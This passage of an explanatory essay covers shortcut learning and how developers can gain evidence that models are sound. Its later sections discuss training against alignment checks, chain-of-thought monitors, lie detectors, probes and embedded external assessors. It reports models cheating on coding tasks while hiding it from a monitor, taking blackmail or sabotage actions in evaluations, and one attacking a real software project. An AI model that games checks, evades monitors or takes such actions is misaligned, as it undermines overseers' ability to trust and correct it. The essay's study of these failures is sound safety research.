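where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The condition requires one $w$ to be the best possible choice in each environment separately. Suppose image source matches the diagnosis 90% of the time at one hospital and 80% at another. The first hospital would do best with a $w$ that relies heavily on source, and the second with one that relies on it less. No single $w$ is best for both, so $\Phi$ has to leave source out.

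That condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the team replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \right\|^2 \right]$$

Here $w$ is a number that scales the model's output. The gradient measures how quickly the loss in one environment changes as the output is scaled, and it is zero when no small rescaling would reduce the loss. The developer sets $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty.

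The method was tested on the task of telling low handwritten digits from high ones. A quarter of the images were deliberately mislabeled, so a network that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Color matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network was right on 87% of the training images and 17% of the test images. A network trained with the penalty was right on 71% of the training images and 67% of the test images.

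Later results were less encouraging. In 2020, Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved that even with simple linear models, the method can fail unless there are more environments than dimensions in the features that vary. If the shortcuts at the developer's hospitals varied in 50 independent ways, she might need data from more than 50 hospitals. The same year, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both helped develop the method, compared it and several others with ordinary training on seven image datasets. When they tuned every method with equal care, none beat ordinary training by more than about one point on average.

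The developer would also have trouble choosing $\lambda$. Her validation score is a poor guide because a network that stops using a helpful shortcut will score worse on data that contains the shortcut, as the network trained on colored digits did.

Even if the method worked perfectly, it would remove only shortcuts that vary between the available environments. If positioning had the same relation to the diagnosis at every hospital, the same $w$ would be best everywhere and the penalty would not discourage the model from using positioning.

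### Constraining the model

Another approach is to restrict the form of the model. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 prostate-cancer patients to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. Doctors expect that survival will not improve as cancer stage rises, other things being equal. But a neural network and a set of decision trees trained on the same data both broke this rule, and the relationships they learned between stage and survival looked quite different from each other.

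The team surveyed clinicians about which features should push the prediction in only one direction. They then built the answers into new decision-tree models as *monotonic constraints*. If $f(s, z)$ is the predicted chance of survival for a patient at stage $s$ with other features $z$, the constraint is

$$f(s+1, z) \le f(s, z)$$

for every $s$ and $z$. A model trained in this way cannot break the rule for any patient, including patients unlike those in the data.

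The constraints did not reduce the models' performance. That fits with underspecification, since a Rashomon set can contain both models that obey the rule and models that break it. The constraint would then remove the rule-breaking models without lowering the best available score. In a separate experiment, the team showed clinicians how constrained and unconstrained models reached their predictions for individual patients. The clinicians noticed the difference more easily for patients on whom the models differed most.

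A monotonic constraint depends on the clinicians being right, and it guarantees only the direction of an effect. For example, a model could satisfy the constraint on stage but still rely on patients' insurance status, which was also in the data, in a way that would fail in another country. All the patients were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005, and no such constraint can ensure that the features that predicted survival then still do.

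Monotonic constraints suit tables of data, where each column has a meaning. They are harder to apply to X-rays, because there is no reason a brighter pixel in one corner should make disease more or less likely. The developer could instead have her pipeline black out everything outside the lungs. Then none of her classifiers could use the text markers or the image edges, whatever the seed. They could still use a difference in brightness between two X-ray machines, and the outline of the blacked-out area might reveal how the patient was positioned.

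### Training models to be different

All of these methods try to keep shortcuts out. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, instead train several models that have to rely on different features, so that a developer can see what her data allows. A new seed is not always enough to produce a clearly different model, so they add a penalty for similarity. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ and an input $x$, the penalty is

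$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\ \nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ measures how much the model's output changes with each pixel. The penalty is 1 if both models are most sensitive to the same change in the image, and 0 if the change that most affects one model has no effect on the other.

This penalty alone is too easy to satisfy. Images have so many pixels that two networks could differ only in their responses to patterns no camera would produce, and so give the same answers on every real picture. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to the ways natural images vary. To learn these variations, they need unlabelled pictures, ideally including the kind the model will be used on.

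In one example, three networks trained to answer questions about pictures gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different visual clues. Asked whether the man to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses, all three wrongly answered yes, and each based its answer on different parts of the picture.

This method might find a sound classifier that ordinary training would almost never produce, but the developer would still have to recognize it. Teney and colleagues say that to choose among the models, she needs something beyond validation, such as data from new conditions or expertise in the task. She also can't learn from the collection how often her usual pipeline produces each kind of model, because the penalty forces the models in the collection to differ.

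### Retraining and counting

To find out how often a pipeline returns sound models, the developer can run it many times and examine each result with a check that she trusts. The calculation is like the one for the 300 clean pairs. If a share $p$ of the pipeline's models are sound, $n$ in a row will be sound with probability $p^n$, so the lower limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

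If 20 out of 20 classifiers pass, the share of sound ones is above about 86%. Higher limits take many more runs:

| Share of sound models is above | Passes in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 86% | 20 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

One failure in 20 would lower the limit from 86% to 78%. If 14 of 20 passed, as they would in the running example, the limit would be about 49%.

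These are cautious limits rather than best estimates. If the developer had initially considered every possible share of sound classifiers equally likely, then after 20 passes the probability that the next classifier is sound would be 21/22, or about 95%. She can use that figure even for a classifier she cannot examine, as long as it comes from the same pipeline.

The calculation assumes that shortcut classifiers always fail the check. If half of them passed, and all sound ones did too, 20 passes would show only that the share of sound classifiers is above 72%. If all shortcut classifiers passed, 20 passes would show nothing about that share. The runs also have to vary in every way the deployed model's run could easily have varied, including any pretraining.

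For an X-ray classifier that takes a few hours to train, 299 runs might be affordable. The 7-billion-parameter language models that Chang and colleagues mention took about 15,000 chip-hours each to pretrain. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 20 such runs would cost $600,000 and 299 would cost about $9 million. If one run of a frontier model cost $100 million, 20 runs would cost $2 billion and 299 about $30 billion, to deploy a single model. A company could retrain a much smaller version of the model instead, but it would need evidence that the share of sound models stays the same as models grow.

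### Rerunning the same seed

A developer who can afford only one run might hope to remove the element of chance by fixing the seed. Chang and colleagues tested how far a seed determines the result. They took one of their pretrained language models with 1 billion parameters and pretrained it twice more, using the original seed, data and code and exactly the same starting weights. After giving all the models the same safety training, they compared which prompts each one failed to refuse:

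| What two models had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same seed and data, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.814 |

Sharing a seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between separate runs and a single run. The original run's different hardware and software do not seem to explain this, because the two reruns used the same kind of machine and their correlation with each other was still only 0.851. A more likely cause is that graphics chips do many additions at once, in an order that can change from run to run. Rounding then makes the totals differ slightly, and these differences can grow during training.

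A developer who always uses the same seed could therefore easily have got a different language model, so her habit does not make her belief safe. She could use software that forces the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, which usually slows training. This would make her run repeatable but no more likely to produce a sound model.

The reruns also limit what a developer can infer about one run from its recipe. Across the study's 25 datasets, the choice of data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, with a wide margin of uncertainty. But the type of attack that worked best on one model also worked best on another model trained on the same data only 27% of the time. A developer who knew that 95% of a recipe's models were sound could reasonably be 95% confident in the next one, but she could not assume it would have the same weak points as the last. A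 hospital that retrains its classifier every year should therefore test each new version.

This evidence comes from fairly small models and from prompts written to get around safety training. Reliance on sound features could be more stable, especially if the pipeline's models have no useful shortcut to learn.

### Luck in the assumptions

Each of these guarantees depends on an assumption, such as that image source is the only shortcut or that the clinicians are right about cancer stage. If the assumption is true only by luck, developers who changed the pipeline are still relying on luck, but in their assumption rather than their choice of model.

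Oh and Jin raise a version of this objection against a possible reply to their own argument. Suppose a scientist allows only models that share the real causal structure of the phenomenon she studies. An accurate explanation of such a model would then describe the phenomenon too. Oh and Jin accept this, but answer that she made a claim about the phenomenon when she chose the architecture, and that neither the model's reliability nor the accuracy of its explanation supports that claim. They say the same about curating data so that image source no longer correlates with the diagnosis.

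They are right that the assumption needs evidence of its own, but the developer can have that evidence. Imagine two developers who each balance their data by source and assume that no other shortcut remains. The first has hospital records showing that staff positioned every patient in the same way and used the same machines for all of them. The second is guessing. Both assumptions are true and both pipelines return only sound classifiers. If the hospitals could easily have worked differently, the second developer is right by luck. The first is not, because different practices would have shown up in her records. (The records could be wrong, but so could almost any source of knowledge.)

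Oh and Jin also point out that a constraint fixes a model only down to a certain level of detail. A model that has to reach its answer through signs of disease cannot use positioning instead, but it can detect those signs by a process unlike anything in the body. This difference matters to the developer only if a shortcut could enter at the finer level.

Uncertainty about the assumption carries over to the model. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that her assumption is true, and that her pipeline returns a sound classifier 99% of the time if it is and 70% of the time if it isn't. The probability that her classifier is sound is then

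$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.70 \approx 0.976$$

A false assumption can also affect every model from the pipeline at once. If all 20 classifiers relied on a shortcut that the developer overlooked when designing her check, all 20 would pass. The best protection is probably to show the assumption to someone who knows the hospitals. A radiographer who knows nothing about neural networks can still say whether staff position very sick patients differently.

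### Large models and outside assessors

Some properties of a model can be proved. The decision trees in the prostate-cancer study cannot predict better survival at a higher stage, and for fairly small networks, software can prove that no slight change to a particular image would change the network's answer. There seems to be no similar proof that any current frontier model uses sound features. The weights alone could hardly provide one, because whether a feature is sound also depends on the conditions in which the model is used.

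Developers of large models are starting to write *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as organized arguments, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, extends the idea to the training process. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behavior, and the company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier run of this kind is allowed to continue. But it treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

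Outsiders can judge such an argument only if they can see how the company trained the model. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

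Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that such evaluators would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge and argues that METR cannot fulfil it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges adds that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time.

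OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this is less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement, which gives Transluce's staff six weeks of access, from early December 2026, to a handful of models, selected evaluations and safety-case documents. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

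Apollo Research's assessment comes closest to addressing the developer's question about her pipeline. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to find out whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the company's controls. If it does, a model that behaves well might be a lucky exception. An assessor who can read the training data might also notice a shortcut the developers missed, just as someone who knew where the COVID-19 images came from could have noticed the shortcut there.

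METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including its intermediate checkpoints and monitoring records. This review may reveal faults that tests of the finished model would miss. But METR cannot tell from a single run how often the same process would have produced a worse model. OpenAI would have to repeat the run to measure that, about 20 times even to reach the 86% limit.

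## Using the same check to choose a model and to vouch for it

How much evidence a pass on a check provides depends on how the developer has already used the check. For example, 95% of sound classifiers and 10% of shortcut classifiers pass the stress test. She could build the test into training, use it to decide which classifiers to keep, or save it for the one she is about to deploy.

### Training against a test or discarding failures

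Matt MacDermott compared the first two uses in a 2025 argument, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses. His argument is about whether a model is *aligned*, meaning that it acts as its developers intend. Suppose a company has a list of training ideas, and a random one produces an aligned model 10% of the time. The company also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

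Out of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones. If the company discards every model that fails and tries another random idea, the model that finally passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18 models in 100 pass, the company will need between five and six attempts on average.

The company could instead penalize models during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass while remaining misaligned. Training works by making small changes, so it would probably find this one. All 100 models would then pass, but only ten (10%) would be aligned. The 50% follows mathematically from his assumptions, but he treats the 10% as only likely, because nobody can be sure how a penalty would affect training.

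In his analogy, someone wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate one sentence. If she stops strangers in the street, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If she puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, the first person to walk past will look up the translation.

### Objections to the 50% figure

The figure of 50% assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently of the others. Critics replied that the ideas come from the same few people and rest on the same understanding of the problem, so they may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. Each failed test is then evidence against the whole list:

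| Failures before the first pass | Chance of alignment if ideas are independent | Chance if they all work or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |

A company that kept trying models until one passed would always get a pass eventually. Before it started, its chance of deploying an aligned model would be 10%, the same as if it had no test.

The developer of the X-ray classifiers should take this seriously if she retrains with new seeds on the same images. In the breast MRI study, the data led every network to rely on the scanner, so retraining until one passed a stress test would only have found a network that still relied on the scanner and passed by chance.

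Developers also look at what went wrong in earlier attempts and choose the next idea accordingly, often aiming for the highest possible score. MacDermott accepts this but thinks it is still much closer to random sampling than training is, and points out that developers overfit to validation data far less than to training data. That seems right for a handful of attempts. But suppose the X-ray developer keeps adjusting her pipeline after seeing which test images her classifiers got wrong, until half of the shortcut classifiers it produces pass. A pass would then raise her confidence from 70% to only 82%, compared with 96% for the original test.

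A low base rate is a problem even if everything else in the example holds. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 2}{0.01 \times 2 + 0.99} \approx 2\%$$

MacDermott concedes this. He was answering the view that if a company detects misalignment, it can only stop development or train against the detector. He wanted to show that it could also discard the model.

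### The case for training on a test

One reply to MacDermott argues that developers should sometimes train on the test anyway. Doing so may make a pass weaker evidence that a model is aligned, but it may also produce more aligned models.

In MacDermott's example the ratio is 9. If training on the test reduced it to 1, half of all models would have to be aligned to match the 50% achieved by discarding models that fail. If the ratio fell only to 3, a quarter would be enough. Whether training could produce enough aligned models depends partly on when the company uses the test. Early in training, a model may be too weak to evade a test that it could easily evade later. Behaving well might then be the easiest way to pass, and that behavior might last.

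If the company in the example can afford only five runs, it has a 37% chance of ending up with no model that passes. If it would then deploy a failed model anyway, it might do better to use the test to improve its first attempt.

The reply also recommends using a good test on cheap trial runs to learn which training ideas to drop. If one idea in ten always works and the others never do, ten trials of each would show about nine passes for the good idea and about one for each of the others. The company could then be nearly certain which idea works, assuming the test's mistakes are unrelated from run to run. But an idea that reliably produced models able to fool the test would pass most often.

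*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favors using some checks in training and holding others back. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers.) It quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all training rewards some imperfect sign of good behavior, so developers can only choose which signs to use. It also describes an OpenAI experiment that shows the danger of using a check in training. A monitor read a model's reasoning during training on coding tasks and penalized signs of cheating, and the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

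The outcome probably depends on how good the check is. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) studied training in which a lie detector helps label a model's answers. It found this safest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies and training kept the model close to a trusted, honest one. Even then, it recommended a separate monitor that is not used in training.

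### Three uses and their likelihood ratios

Suppose the X-ray developer adds images like those in her stress test to the training data, correctly labelled, and all 20 classifiers learn to pass. If none of the six shortcut classifiers has become sound, her confidence should stay at 70%. If three of them have, it should rise to 85%, but because training produced more sound classifiers and not because hers passed. She would have done better to discard the failures:

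| Use of the stress test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| As a training signal | Close to 1 if shortcut classifiers learn to pass | 70%, or more if training makes some of them sound |
| As a selection rule | 9.5 if new candidates do not depend on earlier results, and lower if they do | Up to 96% |
| As a final test, used once | 9.5 | 96% |

She can therefore use a test to choose a classifier and still count the result as evidence, but only once. If she keeps a classifier because it passed, and later reports the same pass as confirmation that she chose well, her confidence should still be 96%. A final test can raise that confidence only if it differs from the test she used to choose.

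Training on the test also makes her belief insensitive again, because a shortcut classifier would have passed as well.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on data close to one of the company's own evaluations. The evaluation puts a model in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before this training, the model took one of these actions in 22% of cases. Training it on similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate to 15%, or to about 3% when the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning. More such data lowered it to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misalignment on audits that the team had kept out of training.

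A second set of training data, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, looked quite unlike the evaluation. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this data improved the evaluation score as much as 85 million tokens of the first kind, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Two models could therefore score about the same on the blackmail evaluation but behave differently elsewhere, and Anthropic could not tell from the score which of them it had.

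Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the evaluation, and its blackmail rate was near zero. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored well, without that training. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

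### Adding a second check

If the developer has used up one check on selection, she can turn to another with the same pass rates. How much it adds depends on how many of the shortcut classifiers that got past the first check also get past the second:

| Share of those classifiers that pass the second check | Confidence after two passes |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 99.5% |
| 30% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 97.7% |
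| 100% (the checks always agree) | 96% |

The risk that her classifier is unsound is about nine times higher in the last row than in the first. She could train classifiers to use a shortcut and run both checks on them to estimate what share of those that pass the first check also pass the second. But only a tenth will pass the first check, so she would need to train about 100 to get ten that do. If one of those ten passed the second check, the true share could still be as high as 39% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and her confidence that her own classifier is sound after it passes both checks might be only 98.2%. Developers of frontier models could not afford 100 extra training runs, so they would have to plant faults by fine-tuning.

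In a similar test, *Did you lie?* (2026) tried lie detectors on language models trained to have known faults. Every detector except one that used a language model as a judge did much worse than when the same models were simply told to lie. The detectors failed in different ways, so combining them might help.

Other checks may share a blind spot. Many deception detectors are *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), research on probes assumes that a deceptive model in some sense represents the difference between its real goals and the ones it shows. A model with harmful goals but no such internal conflict might pass every probe of this kind, so passing five could provide little more assurance than passing one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers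 cannot yet test whether any detector works on strategic deception, the kind that most concerns them. If so, they also cannot measure how often two detectors would miss the same cases of it.

Training against one check may also weaken another, even if the two originally missed different faults. The experiments in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* tested this on a language model that could cheat on coding tasks. The researchers penalized the model for behavior that one monitor rated suspicious, then measured how well several other monitors could still distinguish cheating from honest work. Some of these got worse, although they weren't used in training. It was hard to predict which ones would, and training against a strong monitor seemed to make most of the others better. The experiments covered one small model and one kind of task, so this pattern may not hold elsewhere.

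In some runs, an unused monitor gave the cheating lower suspicion scores than before, but still higher scores than honest work. A developer who kept the old cut-off would miss the cheating. She could recover much of the monitor's value by setting a new cut-off, but she would need fresh examples of known cheating to do so.

### Choosing a model with shifted data

A developer who suspects that ordinary validation will mislead her might instead choose among her models by testing them on images from a new hospital, but this has not always worked.

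Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, studied whether image models can recognize new combinations of familiar properties. A model might see yellow apples and green bananas in training and then have to identify a green apple. In one set of experiments, with more than 3,600 models, the team compared ways of choosing a checkpoint from each run. Ordinary validation used held-out images of familiar combinations. Shifted validation used a combination that the model had not seen in training. The team then compared the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on the test combinations with that of the best checkpoint in the run:

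| Basis for choosing | Average shortfall from the best checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 9.26 points |
| Shifted validation | 9.97 points |

Ordinary validation did slightly better, and a weighted mix of the two did not beat it. One likely reason is that the shifted set contained only a single combination, and a checkpoint that handles green apples well may be poor at small red cubes. A new hospital could mislead the X-ray developer in the same way if its peculiarities were unlike those of the hospitals where she will deploy. The difference of 0.71 points is also small beside the shortfall that both methods left. (Part of that shortfall was unavoidable, because the best checkpoint was the one that scored highest on the test itself, which includes some luck.)

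Shifted data did help in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tried to predict from training data whether a language model would become misaligned. The forecasts had to work for stronger language models than any the forecasting methods had learned from. On ordinary validation data, which contained only the weaker models, flexible methods such as neural networks reached an AUC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for a simple linear method. The researchers suspected overfitting, so they left out each of the 12 weaker models in turn, trained each method on the other 11, and tested it on the one left out. The linear method then came first with 0.80, against 0.78 to 0.80 for the others. The researchers fixed every choice before testing once on the stronger models, where the linear method scored 0.79 and the flexible ones 0.74 to 0.77.

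The linear method won the deciding comparison so narrowly that some luck may have been involved. But the exercise did remove the misleading advantage that ordinary validation had given the flexible methods. It also imitated the real task more closely than a single unseen combination could, because it averaged over 12 changes broadly like the one that mattered. If the X-ray developer had data from a dozen hospitals, she could do the same by leaving out each one in turn, but she would need a thirteenth for her final test.

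### Keeping evaluations out of training

Frontier developers face the same choice about their alignment evaluations. In 2025 a commentator who writes as nostalgebraist criticized Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models. As he read it, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many checkpoints, used the results to guide training and planned to release a model once it got good enough results. The released model might then be the first "lucky roll" to pass those tests, and still share the other checkpoints' tendency to fail similar ones.

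Two of the report's co-authors replied. One said that the company had not iterated very hard against the assessment, which was never meant to prove the model safe. The other acknowledged that the team had not held any evaluation back until the end, but said it had relied less on evaluations that had already informed training. He also argued that a model hiding bad aims would probably have revealed them at some earlier checkpoint, which is a reason to test throughout training and not only at the end.

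By April 2026 Anthropic had a more formal system, which it compares in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview to splitting data into training, validation and test sets. Its audits and its monitoring of training and deployment serve as the test set, and it does not train on them directly. When they reveal a problem, staff write a simple evaluation that reproduces it and use that to try out fixes. The data for the fix comes from a third source. In a study of small models, Anthropic researchers similarly used some benchmarks to improve a model and held out others.

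The separation is still incomplete, because the company changes its training after a failed audit. Later models are therefore partly a product of the audits, and passing an audit is weaker evidence for them than passing a test that nobody had used before. To have a strict final test, the company would need to write a new one after each failure.

The system also depends on carrying out the plan correctly. Anthropic intended to keep Mythos Preview's written reasoning out of the grading, but a technical error exposed it to the grading code in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts it as at least the second independent incident of this kind. It argues that inspecting 100 random samples of what the grading code received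 would probably have caught the error. At a rate of 8%, the chance that at least one of the 100 would be affected is above 99.9%. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding an earlier error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's safety argument did not rely heavily on the written reasoning, and credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training.

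Even an evaluation that is never used in training can miss severe misalignment. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the UK institute's test in July 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. Holding an audit back preserves its likelihood ratio, but cannot raise a ratio that was low because the audit rarely put models in situations like that one.
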